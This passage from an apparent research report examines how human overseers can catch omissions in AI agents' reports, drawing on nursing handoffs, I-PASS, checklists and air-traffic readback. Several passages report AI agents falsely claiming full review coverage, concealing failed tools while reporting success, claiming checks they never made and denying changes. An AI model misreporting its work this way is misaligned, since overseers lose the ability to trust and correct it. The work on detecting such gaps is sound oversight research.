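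Knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory, had a stronger correlation with performance, at 0.44. In the file review, the overseer would have this kind of knowledge if she knew that the agent's log lists the files it opened, even if she didn't know which files those were. But *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the analysis with newer studies and found that similar and accurate mental models were more strongly linked to performance than transactive memory was, so it isn't clear which kind of knowledge matters more.

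Neither the flight simulation nor the 2010 meta-analysis reports how often people noticed that information was missing. This research measured performance by outcomes such as simulation scores, targets destroyed and supervisors' ratings. The closest measure is a category of teamwork that correlated with team cognition at 0.29. That category includes coordination as well as monitoring progress and systems, so we can't tell how much of the correlation reflects noticing anything. Bisbey and colleagues, writing about expert teams, address detection more directly. They say that teams with inaccurate or unshared models can fail to recognise signs of a problem and may skip steps in a procedure, but they are summarising earlier work and give no detection rate.

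Agreement is also easier to measure than accuracy. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus included 23 studies of how similar members' models were and excluded research that compared members only with an expert. The maintainer and her agent could score high on such a measure even if they wrongly agreed on 27 files.

There are still reasons to think the findings apply to overseers. Lim and Klein (2006) describe theorists' view that similar models help teams coordinate when time is short and members have little chance to talk. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2021), found that team cognition matters most when a team's composition, leadership, structure and technology offer few substitutes for it. An overseer who steps away until the report is finished has little chance to talk with the AI during the work, so she depends heavily on what she knew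 before it began.

### When shared knowledge keeps people quiet

People who can coordinate without talking also have a reason to leave things out. Someone who assumes that a colleague already knows a fact sees no need to mention it, and the colleague doesn't ask because they assume that anything new would have come up.

Fernandes, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, interviewed 44 nurses and nursing technicians at six clinics in Ceará, Brazil. The staff had worked at their clinics for 7.3 years on average. Haemodialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, so the same patients keep coming back. Some of the staff thought it unnecessary to pass on everything at the end of a shift, especially identifying details, because the team already knew the patients. One technician said, "They are simple things,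 and they are the same things."

Leaving out a patient's name is not an omission under the purpose test if the next nurse has known the patient for years. It would be an omission if the next nurse were new, and a nurse used to handing over to experienced colleagues might not think to include the name.

Knowing a patient well is less helpful for knowing what has changed today. One technician described a patient who was having dialysis without heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting in the machine, and the second-shift technician had not been told. Fernandes and colleagues do not attribute this failure to familiarity, and staff generally blamed forgotten information on busy shifts and the lack of a standard list. But anyone used to giving a patient heparin will expect to give it again, so the next shift needs to be told about the change.

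The nurses in charge had about 40 patients each and said they couldn't discuss every one, so they passed on incidents and unfinished tasks. A nurse who hears about two of her 40 patients has to decide what silence about the other 38 means, much like the overseer with her 40 files. The nurse has better reason to assume that silence means nothing unusual happened, since she knows the patients and the colleague who is leaving. The study relied on interviews, so it can't show how often that assumption was wrong, or whether familiar colleagues leave out more than strangers do.

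Groups also spend too much time discussing what everyone already knows. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best given all the evidence. When every member had read all the evidence, more than four fifths of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the candidate's strengths among the members, so that no member knew all of them but the group could piece them together by talking. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

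Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact that they know. The chance that a fact comes up when $n$ people know it is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^n$$

A fact known to all four members of a group has a 76% chance of coming up in discussion, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members may also settle on a favourite before the discussion and then argue for it.

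Teams that share less information also tend to perform worse outside these experiments. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, report a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, counting both common information and information specific to one member's expertise. Marlow et al. (2018) cite earlier meta-analyses that linked better performance to sharing information that only certain members held.

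In hidden-profile experiments, researchers know what each group member has read, so they can count what goes unmentioned, but they don't measure whether listeners notice the omissions. Only the agent knows which files it didn't open, so this won't come up if it and the overseer discuss only what they both know about the service. The agent can reasonably leave out shared knowledge that stays the same, such as the purpose of the refund code, but the overseer can't already know which files it opened, because the list is new for each run.

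### What overseers know about an AI system's failures

An overseer also needs to know when her agent tends not to look for something, and when it tends not to report that it didn't look. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied a simpler version of this problem in "Beyond Accuracy" (2019). Their participants decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendations and had to learn where it went wrong. They learned this better when the errors followed a simple rule and occurred consistently. In a related paper the same year, the researchers showed that updating an AI system could make it more accurate but make the human and AI together less accurate, if the update introduced errors where the user had learned to rely on the system.

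Participants in those experiments could learn from the results of their decisions. An overseer can rarely learn about omissions this way, so her mental model of them may be based on the few that caused visible trouble. As the OverclaimBench results showed, what she learns about one AI system may not apply to another.

Developers form such mental models from everyday work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of software agents in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. One developer said that knowing what an agent usually gets right and wrong helped when planning its work. Another had noticed that agents start doing unrequested things after 30 minutes to an hour on a job. A third estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions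 were wrong 10% of the time, and found that the agent sounded just as confident when its explanations were wrong.

Those patterns mostly concern mistakes that a developer can see. One developer also looked for omissions. The developer spot-checked whether the agent had overlooked important files, and had it diagram how data moved through the code to see whether any key components were missing. Both checks depend on knowing which files and components matter.

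Developers who lacked that knowledge tended to defer to the agent. One who had never used a software library felt they had to trust the model's use of it. Another released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Go programs usually check for an error after each operation that might fail, and a newcomer could read every line without noticing a missing check. These accounts fit the coding experiment in which stronger programmers resolved more of the silent defects.

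In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues doubt that overseers can keep an adequate mental model of an agent. They point out that the agent's reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges with other components are long, dense and produced faster than anyone can review them. They also argue that governance rules call for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits but barely address whether people realistically can.

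They also apply Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", a 1983 argument that the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. The maintainer may know her 40 files because she wrote many of them, but after a year of handing changes to an agent, she may know them no better than the stand-in does. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already described their own understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite on fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it remains uncertain how fast an overseer's expectations decay.

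### Can an AI system hold its half of a shared model?

An AI agent can arguably share a mental model with its overseer, because the definition depends on what the knowledge allows team members to do. An agent that has a project's instructions in its context can predict what a task requires and adapt its work to the overseer's, regardless of what happens inside it. Many of the developers tried to build this shared knowledge by drafting plans with the agent before it began, so that both worked from the same account of the solution. One described a constantly updated file of instructions for the agent as the most important asset. Researchers could also measure the shared model in the usual way, by asking the agent to rate how closely concepts are related, as Mathieu's team asked its students, and comparing its ratings with the overseer's.

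However, an agent may not retain its part of a shared mental model, or may not act on it. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and then made a different one. Others found that agents missed requirements that any colleague would consider obvious. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that people can usually infer such requirements and adjust as they go, while the agents made brittle decisions without detailed instructions. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and newer agents may have fewer of these problems.

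In the more recent OverclaimBench, agents usually misled the reader about incomplete reviews even though the expectation was in writing. Among Mathieu's students, similar mental models were associated with better performance only through better teamwork. An agent that could describe a complete review perfectly, but neither carried it out nor disclosed the gap, would share the mental model without improving the team's performance.

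An overseer can use a shared plan without settling what the agent knows. If the plan is to open all 40 files, even the stand-in can compare the report with it. But several of the developers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent then did. One said that they just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves time, and it is less risky on the small tasks that these developers usually delegated. In a 40-file review, an overseer who relies on the plan may see faults reported in only two files and conclude that the agent found the other 38 clean, because she remembers that it planned to open them all.

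## What standard reporting formats reveal and what they hide

A standard reporting format is a fixed list of fields to fill in for every report of a certain kind. It helps an overseer who doesn't know what to expect, such as the stand-in who had never seen the payment service, because he can see which fields the agent left empty. But he can't tell from an empty field whether the agent found nothing or never looked. A stricter format makes this clear by requiring one of three entries for each item: "found", "looked for and not found", or "not checked".

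### The file review on a form

Suppose the company requires such a form after every security review. Here is an invented example of what an honest agent that did the same work as before might hand in.

| Field | Agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Files opened | 27 of 40 |
| Files not opened | 13, listed by name |
| Missing permission checks | Found: the refund code never checks who is making the request |
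| Card numbers in logs | Found: the error log stores full card numbers |
| Stored passwords | Looked for and not found: searched the opened files for the word "password" |
| Outdated libraries | Not checked |
| Steps that failed | The test suite stopped halfway with an error |

The free-text report described only the two faults. With the form, even the stand-in can see that the agent skipped 13 files, ignored the libraries and never finished the tests. He can also see which files are more likely to contain a problem. By the rough estimates given earlier, the chance is 9.8% for an unopened file and 1.8% for a blank file that the agent read in full.

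The form can still hide other gaps. The agent may have read code with a second missing permission check without recognising the problem, and the entry "found" could lead a reader to think it caught them all. The search would miss a password stored under the name "secret", and the overseer can suspect this only because the entry describes the search rather than giving just a tick. The form has no row for arithmetic, so nothing prompts the agent to look for an error that pays refunds twice. If the agent supplies the total itself, it could leave the 13 files out of both numbers and write "27 of 27", so the total has to come from another source, such as a directory listing.

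If the agent recognised a fault and withholds it, it has to make a false statement on the form, which the overseer can at least test.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Much of the evidence on such formats comes from hospitals. SBAR, which *Individuals with Sickle Cell Disease Using SBAR as a Communication Tool* describes as widely used among health professionals, arranges a message under four headings: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor might say that a patient's blood pressure has dropped to 85 over 50 (situation), that he had bowel surgery yesterday (background), that he may be bleeding (assessment) and that the doctor should come at once (recommendation). The last two headings prompt her to state a judgement and a request that she might otherwise leave the doctor to infer, but none of the four prompts her to say what she hasn't checked.

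I-PASS covers a whole patient at the end of a shift. The middle column below follows the definitions in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024), and the last column applies each field to the file review.

| Field | What the outgoing doctor covers | In the file review |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, and how urgent the case is | "Not ready for release" |
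| Patient summary | History, reason for admission, course so far, plan | What the service does and what the agent found |
| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | "Open the 13 remaining files" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong and how to respond | "If the release can't wait, switch off refunds" |
| Synthesis by receiver | Nothing: the incoming doctor sums up | The overseer's own summary |

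Huber and colleagues studied what doctors leave out when they have no set format. In a simulation at the University Hospitals of Geneva, 30 physicians handed over patients to a colleague, and three senior doctors decided what each handover should have contained. On average, the physicians passed on 51.9% of that content. Supervisors, who had on average 6.5 more years of experience, did no better than residents.

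Contingency plans were missing from 54% of the handovers. Some of these omissions were correct, since the senior doctors' list contained no contingency plan for three of the eight cases. But for three of the other five, only 27% to 36% of the handovers mentioned any. A colleague who hears no contingency plan can't tell whether the doctor expects no trouble or forgot to think about it.

I-PASS can deal with this by allowing a negative entry. In the main trial of the format, researchers scoring handovers counted the action list as present if it showed there was nothing to do, and the contingency plan as present if the doctor stated that no problems were likely.

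### What happened when hospitals introduced the formats

Amy Starmer and colleagues ran that trial, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then recorded errors for the same six months a year later. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning injuries caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

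The trial measured both information missing from handovers and harm to patients. All nine elements the researchers looked for in written handovers, including allergies, became more common, and so did all five in spoken ones. The researchers did not measure whether the incoming doctors noticed when something was missing.

The trial had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. Starmer's team considered this unlikely, partly because the rate of unpreventable injuries hardly changed. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, did not fall significantly even though more handovers included a medication list.

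It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the format, because the hospitals introduced I-PASS together with a two-hour workshop, role-play, a computer course, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say which parts mattered most.

A small study from Iran separates the effect of training from that of the format more clearly. Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, observed 120 handovers between operating-room staff changing shifts during surgery. Sixty took place before any training. In the other 60, all the staff had learned about a checklist covering matters such as fluids, instruments, tissue samples and counts, but only some had it on the wall in front of them.

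| Share of information omitted | Before training | Trained, no checklist | Trained, checklist on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub staff (who handle the sterile instruments) | 18.0% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Circulating staff (who work outside the sterile area) | 17.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different starting figures, 19.5% and 16.8%. Only the groups with the checklist in view omitted significantly less than before, which suggests that a written list helps beyond what people remember from a lesson. But the improvement was modest. If all 17 items the researchers looked for applied, scrub staff went from omitting about three to about two, and one handover with the checklist still lacked 72% of its content. The study was small and not randomised, and it measured omissions in the handovers, not whether recipients noticed them or whether patients were harmed.

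With the checklist, average staff satisfaction rose from 67.5% to 85.5%, but the share who agreed that they had received information on things to follow up fell from 75% to 66%. That fall may be due to chance, since there were only about 30 questionnaires, but it is a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of completeness.

The evidence for SBAR has a similar weakness. *Structured patient handover in high-risk areas*, a German review, describes a comparison of two hospitals in which reported communication errors were 11% with SBAR and 31% without it. The hospital that adopted SBAR also trained the whole team, handed out pocket cards and put up posters, so the format alone may not explain the difference. Staff can also report only the errors they notice, so neither figure includes omissions that nobody discovered.

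Improvements in handover completeness can last. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still more common after 18 months. They found no significant difference in the harms they tracked, such as readmissions and urinary infections, but these have many causes besides handovers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit. Elsewhere, getting staff to keep using the format has been hard, and *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this its most evident limitation.

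*Ten-year results of quality assurance in radiotherapy chart round* describes work closer to an overseer's. Staff in a radiotherapy department met weekly to check patients' charts against a fixed list of criteria. Over ten years and 2,597 patients, they found 105 charts without properly documented scans, 45 without properly documented tissue results and 23 without a medical history. So a list does let people detect omissions in finished documents, but without a second check of the same charts, nobody knows how many they missed. Staff later corrected only 48 of the 105 charts with missing scan documentation.

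### Recording only what is abnormal

Explicit negatives take time to write. A nurse who checks a stable patient's breathing, skin, pain and wound on each of three shifts would record twelve normal findings a day. In charting by exception, nurses record only findings outside the expected norms, so a missing entry officially means that the finding was normal. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Who decides the use of charting by exception?* notes that the method can save time and reduce redundancy. An abnormal finding may also be easier to spot on a page that isn't full of normal ones.

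The method depends on a written definition of "normal", which the college expects employers to provide, and on nurses checking everything the definition covers. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, describes a version where nurses choose a statement such as "within defined limits" from a menu for each body system. This is an explicit negative in shorthand, since the nurse has to select it. Its meaning depends on the definition, so Burke, in *I've been asked to write a new book chapter "Charting by Exception*, advises organisations to archive every version of it.

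*Lama v. Borras* (1994), a decision by the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes a patient who developed a serious infection at a hospital in Puerto Rico that used a looser version. Roberto Romero Lama had a second back operation on 15 May 1986. On 17 May a nurse noted that his bandage was "very bloody", and over the next two days he had pain at the wound and soiled the bandage again. He spent the night of 20 May screaming in pain, and the next day a doctor diagnosed an infection between the discs of his spine.

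The hospital had told its nurses to write such observations only to record an important change, although a health regulation required notes on every shift. One former nurse testified that she would not record a patient's pain if she gave him nothing for it or only an aspirin-type drug. The chance that the chart would mention mild pain ($m$ in the earlier formula) was therefore low, so a blank was poor evidence that the patient felt none.

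The jury found the hospital and the surgeon liable and awarded $600,000. The appeals court held that the jury could reasonably infer that patchy notes had delayed the diagnosis, but agreed with the trial judge that the case was "by no means the strongest". Nobody proved that nurses saw warning signs and left them out of the notes. The nurses had recorded the patient's temperature, and there was some evidence that he had no fever until the day of the diagnosis. The ruling concerned a hospital that broke a specific regulation and does not show that charting by exception usually harms patients.

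Staff can also disagree about what counts as an exception. *Are you charting by exception*, an article for managers of surgery centres, gives the example of a nurse who tells a doctor about an abnormal test result. Some nurses didn't record telling the doctor because doing so is normal practice, but the result was not normal for the patient. Nurses can also copy each other's omissions. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* (2026), a nurse said she left her thoughts during assessments out of the record because experienced colleagues had not written theirs down.

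The free-text report on the 40 files is charting by exception without the safeguards. The agent wrote down only the abnormal findings, but nobody had defined "normal" or required it to check every file. The main argument for the method, that it saves the writer time, is also weaker here. An agent can write 38 explicit negatives in seconds, although a person still has to read them.

### How forms fail

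People under pressure fill in boxes by default. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* describes an Ontario hospital where nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the operation, when the team had yet to carry out many of the steps. The hospital had to report only the percentage of operations in which staff had performed the checklist, and nobody audited the figure. Under these conditions, a fully ticked form is weak evidence that the team completed the steps.

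AI agents can do something similar without a form. In one test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model also claimed that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. The faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification beside it. Smyth and colleagues conclude that both claims describe the document the model expected rather than the one it was given. The model would probably also have ticked a box labelled "every step justified".

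A list may also make it harder to think of anything that isn't on it. The fault-tree experiment suggests that adding an "other" row to a form may help less than its designer hopes. Hospital records offer weak support for this concern. *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities* reports that notes on gallbladder patients in Korea consisted mostly of similar standard statements, with little free text about the individual. But the nurses might have written no more about each patient on a blank page.

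Forms can grow too long to be useful. According to *For Residents, by Residents*, one American hospital introduced a handover tool that automatically listed each patient's vital signs, medications, laboratory results and more. It produced packets of 40 to 60 pages for the night team yet had no place for the doctor's assessment or the plan of care, and few residents adopted it. The hospital did not measure how carefully residents read the packets, but a form's length is a poor guide to whether it contains what the next person needs.

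The form for the file review could have the same problem. If it covered eight types of fault in each of 40 files, it would have 320 entries, and an overseer who spent three seconds on each would need 16 minutes. She would probably skim, and could miss a single entry marked "not checked". A sensible compromise is for the agent to fill in every entry but show her the faults, unchecked items and failed steps first, with the explicit negatives below. This gives her the short page that charting by exception offers, and the agent still has to record an answer for every item.

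### Requiring agents to declare what they skipped

A form for an AI agent would need fields for the scope of the work, the steps it skipped and the checks that failed. The last field is needed because agents are known to hide failures. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which Guo and others gave agents broken tools or withheld files the agents needed, and the agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. But an agent that would conceal a failed check in free text can also write "none" on the form.

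OverclaimBench gives some idea of how much harm a false entry could do. Agents were asked to say how they had scoped their reviews, which amounts to a required field without a fixed set of answers, and 409 of them falsely claimed full coverage. Even if the agents behind all 366 complete reviews had also claimed full coverage, only 47% of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

Suppose a form had required the 213 agents that left a gap undisclosed to choose an answer. If all of them had admitted the gap, overseers would have learned of 47% of the incomplete reviews instead of 20%. If all of them had claimed full coverage, only 366 of 988 such claims (37%) would have been true, and 213 blanks that a careful reader might have questioned would have become false assurances. A forced choice would have changed nothing for Claude Opus 5, which left no gap undisclosed, but for Grok-4.6, which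 left 54 undisclosed, the share of true claims could have been between 23% and 69%.

The wording of the fields probably matters. An agent can falsely answer a yes-or-no question about completeness in one word, but if it has to list the unopened files by name, the overseer can spot-check the list. Questions about an agent's general habits look less promising. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked language models how they would behave in various situations, then compared the answers with what the models did. When the researchers asked directly, the correlation was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means the answers are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, but the researchers suspect that even this reflects knowledge of AI assistants in general, not of the model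 itself. The experiment tested predictions, so it doesn't show how well models report on finished work, but it suggests that a form should ask "Which files did you not open?" rather than "Do you usually read everything?"

#### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to make the entries more honest. In 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task. An agent that admits to skipping 13 files can therefore earn the full reward for its confession, however well or badly it did the review.

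According to the same paper, the confessions had a low rate of false negatives, cases where the model misbehaves and the confession doesn't reveal it. As with OpenAI's figure for everyday coding tasks, a low rate is less reassuring if it is a share of all answers rather than only those involving misbehaviour.

Li and others trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models also became more willing to admit hidden goals under adversarial questioning. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on after the model finishes its main answer. Because the adapter is off while the model works, training it cannot make the model worse at the task. The paper notes that training the whole model to confess could in theory do so.

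A confession covers only what the model recognises as a lapse. An agent may be able to report that it skipped 13 files, but it won't confess to missing a faulty permission check if it read the check and thought it was fine. A separate confession also gives the overseer another document to read, and it doesn't help if she approves the release after reading only the main report.

OverclaimBench used an AI judge instead of human readers and did not compare formats. The hospital studies tested handovers between people. To find out whether a form helps overseers of AI agents, researchers would need to show people the same agent's work in free text and on a form. They would also need to count the gaps readers notice and the false entries they accept, because a neatly completed form could increase both.

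## What readback can and cannot catch

A form includes only the questions its designer thought of. An overseer can also reply to the agent in her own words, and the simplest useful reply is readback, in which the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it. The sender listens for mistakes in the repetition, which is called hearback. Air traffic control relies on both, and researchers have measured how often each fails.

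### The loop in air traffic control

A controller radios an instruction, for example to descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot repeats it and adds the aircraft's call sign. The controller compares the repetition with the instruction and corrects any difference. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) describes an exchange in which the pilot repeated 12,000 feet as 2,000 and the controller did not notice.

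Cardosi's recordings came from centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers the controllers who guide aircraft into and out of busy airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) is based on ten hours of recordings from June 2016.

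| Recordings | Instructions | Readback errors | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, published 1993 | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Approach and departure, published 1996 | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 32 (40%) |
| Between airports, recorded 2016 | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

Pilots made few mistakes, but controllers missed a substantial share of them. The rates of 11% and 22% rest on so few errors that the difference between them means little. The higher rate near airports is probably real. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) gives similar figures for airports themselves, where controllers missed 37% of errors on tower frequencies and 50% on ground frequencies.

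Other studies have found more errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of approach control that found a readback error rate of 6%, with controllers missing 92% of the errors. Differences in method may explain the gap, much as they do in the audits of AI scribes.

In their 1998 report, Cardosi and colleagues blame missed errors mainly on expectation. More than 99% of readbacks are correct, so controllers tend to hear the correct readback they expect. An overseer who has read many accurate reports is in a similar position. But expectation can also help controllers catch errors. In the approach recordings, controllers missed 16 of 29 heading errors but only 3 of 14 altitude errors. The report suggests that altitude errors were easier to catch because controllers routinely assign the same altitudes.

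Long messages are harder to repeat. In the same recordings, messages with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of the readbacks but 51% of the errors. Pilots also leave things out of long readbacks or skip them. In one incident from the 1998 report, a first officer asked to fly direct to a waypoint and the controller refused with the word "unable". The other pilot heard "when able". The first officer answered with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to correct the mistake. An overseer who replies "thanks, looks good" to an agent's report also doesn't show what they understood, so the agent can't correct a misunderstanding.

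This habit can change. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that pilots fully read back more than 82% of approach controllers' messages in 2004, up from 60% in the 1996 study.

### Laboratory results by telephone

Hospital laboratories phone urgent results to the wards, and Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, took the idea of repeating them from aviation. At Tygerberg Hospital in South Africa, chemical pathologists monitored such calls for a month and required whoever answered to repeat the patient's name, folder number and results. They detected 51 errors in 472 calls, a rate of 10.8%. Only 5.9% of the errors were in the patient's name, while about two thirds were in the folder number, probably because a wrong digit doesn't look out of place.

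Readback catches errors like these well because the caller has the correct number in front of her. But if the laboratory had found two dangerous results and the caller mentioned only one, the doctor would repeat that one correctly, and the readback would not reveal the omission.

### Items the sender leaves out

Readback compares what the receiver repeats with what the sender said. It can expose items that the receiver dropped, altered or added. If the sender leaves out something she should have conveyed, a receiver who only repeats what he heard can't mention it, so the two versions can match even though the item is missing from both.

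| What goes wrong | $S$ | $T$ | $R$ | Do $T$ and $R$ match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot mishears an altitude | 12,000 feet | 12,000 feet | 2,000 feet | No |
| The controller says the wrong heading | 050 | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| The controller forgets a frequency change | New frequency | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| The agent leaves out the unopened files | Two faults, 13 unopened files | Two faults | Two faults | Yes |

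The problem in the third row is common in practice. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of incidents in which Kansas City controllers lost contact with an aircraft. The incident reports attributed 22% to the controller failing to issue the frequency change, 14% to the controller issuing the wrong frequency, and 13% to pilot error. Lennertz and colleagues caution that these causes may not be representative of all such incidents.

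Putting messages in writing solves only the problem in the first row. Lennertz and colleagues expect text messages to eliminate readback and hearback errors, but they note that a controller can still send an instruction by accident and a pilot can still misread one. AI agents' reports are usually in writing already, so an overseer who repeats one back word for word checks little except whether she read it correctly.

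### Two ways to recover a missing item

The sender may hear the repetition and remember what she left out. In effect, she compares $R$ with $S$, which only she knows. In the 1998 report, Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers use readbacks to check both that the pilot heard what they said and that they said what they meant.

Controllers don't always notice their own mistakes when pilots read them back. Of the 407 communication errors in that report, 18% fell into a group made up mostly of cases in which the pilot correctly repeated a wrong instruction and the controller failed to notice, as with the heading in the table. These cases come from voluntary incident reports, which seldom include errors that somebody caught in time, so we can't use them to estimate how often controllers do notice. I expect a forgotten item to be harder to recover than a wrong one, because the controller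 can hear a wrong number such as "200" in the readback, but an item she never mentioned won't be in it.

The receiver can also state a conclusion that the missing item would contradict. This is useful but fails easily, as another incident shows. A controller told a pilot to turn left to heading 270. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270", meaning that he was descending from 31,000 to 27,000 feet. The controller took 310 to be the old heading. The aircraft descended and came closer to other traffic than the rules allow. The error was a misunderstanding rather than an omission, but the pilot had announced his plan, and if he had added the word "feet", the controller could have stopped him.

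Readback exposes an omission only if the receiver's conclusion is specific enough to conflict with the missing item. The sender also has to know about the item, notice the conflict and be willing to point it out.

### The receiver's own synthesis

The last step of I-PASS, the incoming doctor's summary, allows this kind of reply because she uses her own words and can include what she concluded from the handover as well as what she heard.

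In the Geneva simulation, each of the 30 physicians received a scripted handover of four patients before handing over any themselves. They were free to ask questions, and all of them did. Only one physician summarised what had been said, and for only one patient. Huber and colleagues say summarising is not yet a local habit. Only two of the 30 had received any training in handing over patients.

When the physicians then handed over to a colleague, they conveyed about half of the essential information on average, with a range of 16% to 68%. In one case, the patient had a rash that looked like an allergic reaction, and none of the physicians thought to stop his ibuprofen. A colleague who repeated "a rash, probably allergic" would not have exposed this gap. If she had asked, "So he stays on all his current medicines tonight?", the physician would have had a reason to go through the list, which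 could help even if the physician had overlooked the ibuprofen rather than just forgotten to mention it.

That reply is invented, and the study can't show how much a summary would have recovered. The colleague was one of the researchers, who had not designed the simulation to test this step. The I-PASS trial introduced the summary together with the rest of the programme, so it doesn't isolate the summary's effect either.

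### AI systems that check readbacks

Recent research has used software to check readbacks. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes a system that detected 81% of readback errors in recordings from Icelandic airspace. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model for the same purpose. In one of its examples, a controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back 30. The language model marked the readback as wrong, although another part of the system had passed it.

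Such software can also detect when the pilot leaves something out. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which grades readback errors by their likely consequences, gives the example of a pilot who repeats "turn left" but not the heading. The software detects this omission by comparing $R$ with $T$. If the controller had forgotten to give a heading, the comparison would show no error.

Some omissions from a readback don't matter, which makes automatic checking harder. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. In one, the controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot's readback left out the turn. The controller did not correct the omission, possibly because a right turn was clearly the quickest way to the runway.

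*A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) comes closer to the overseer's situation because a person checks what an AI system says. Trainee controllers talk to a simulated pilot that can make deliberate mistakes, such as replying "turning left" when told to turn right. Overseers could practise similarly on reports from which a trainer has removed a known item. This is only a suggestion, since the simulated pilot's mistakes are again differences between $R$ and $T$.

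These studies don't test whether an overseer can uncover an omission by summarising an AI agent's report back to it. The advice that follows is based on an analogy with pilots and doctors.

### Questions for an AI agent

Suppose the overseer replies to the report on the payment service with "You found two faults". The agent can truthfully answer yes without telling her anything about the other 38 files. If she instead asks, "So you read all 40 files and skipped no tests?", she states what she assumed from the report's omissions. An honest agent that knows it skipped 13 files has to correct her, and if the agent says yes, she has a specific claim to check.

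The question contains two claims, so a plain "no" doesn't tell her which is false. It also suggests the answer she hopes for, and language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe (sycophancy). She could avoid both problems by asking "Which of the 40 files did you not open?" and "Which tests did not finish?"

Stating a conclusion is useful even when the overseer doesn't know exactly what to ask. The stand-in may not know that there are 40 files, but he can write, "I'm going to release the whole service this afternoon because your review found only these two problems." Like the pilot who announces his descent, he has said what he is about to do, and an agent with the 13 unopened files in its log has a reason to object. But his summary can't expose an assumption he doesn't state. If he writes only that he will fix the two faults, the agent has nothing to contradict.

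The overseer can also use readback on her own instructions before the work starts. She asks the agent to describe the job in its own words, including what it will leave out. If it replies that it will review the 27 files in the main payment folder, she learns that it plans to skip the other 13 while there is still time to add them. This checks only whether the agent understands the job, not whether it will do what it described.

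#### Why the answer needs checking

An agent can be sincerely wrong, for example about files its subagents skipped. It can also give false answers about its own work, as the OpenAI agent did when it denied a change it had made.

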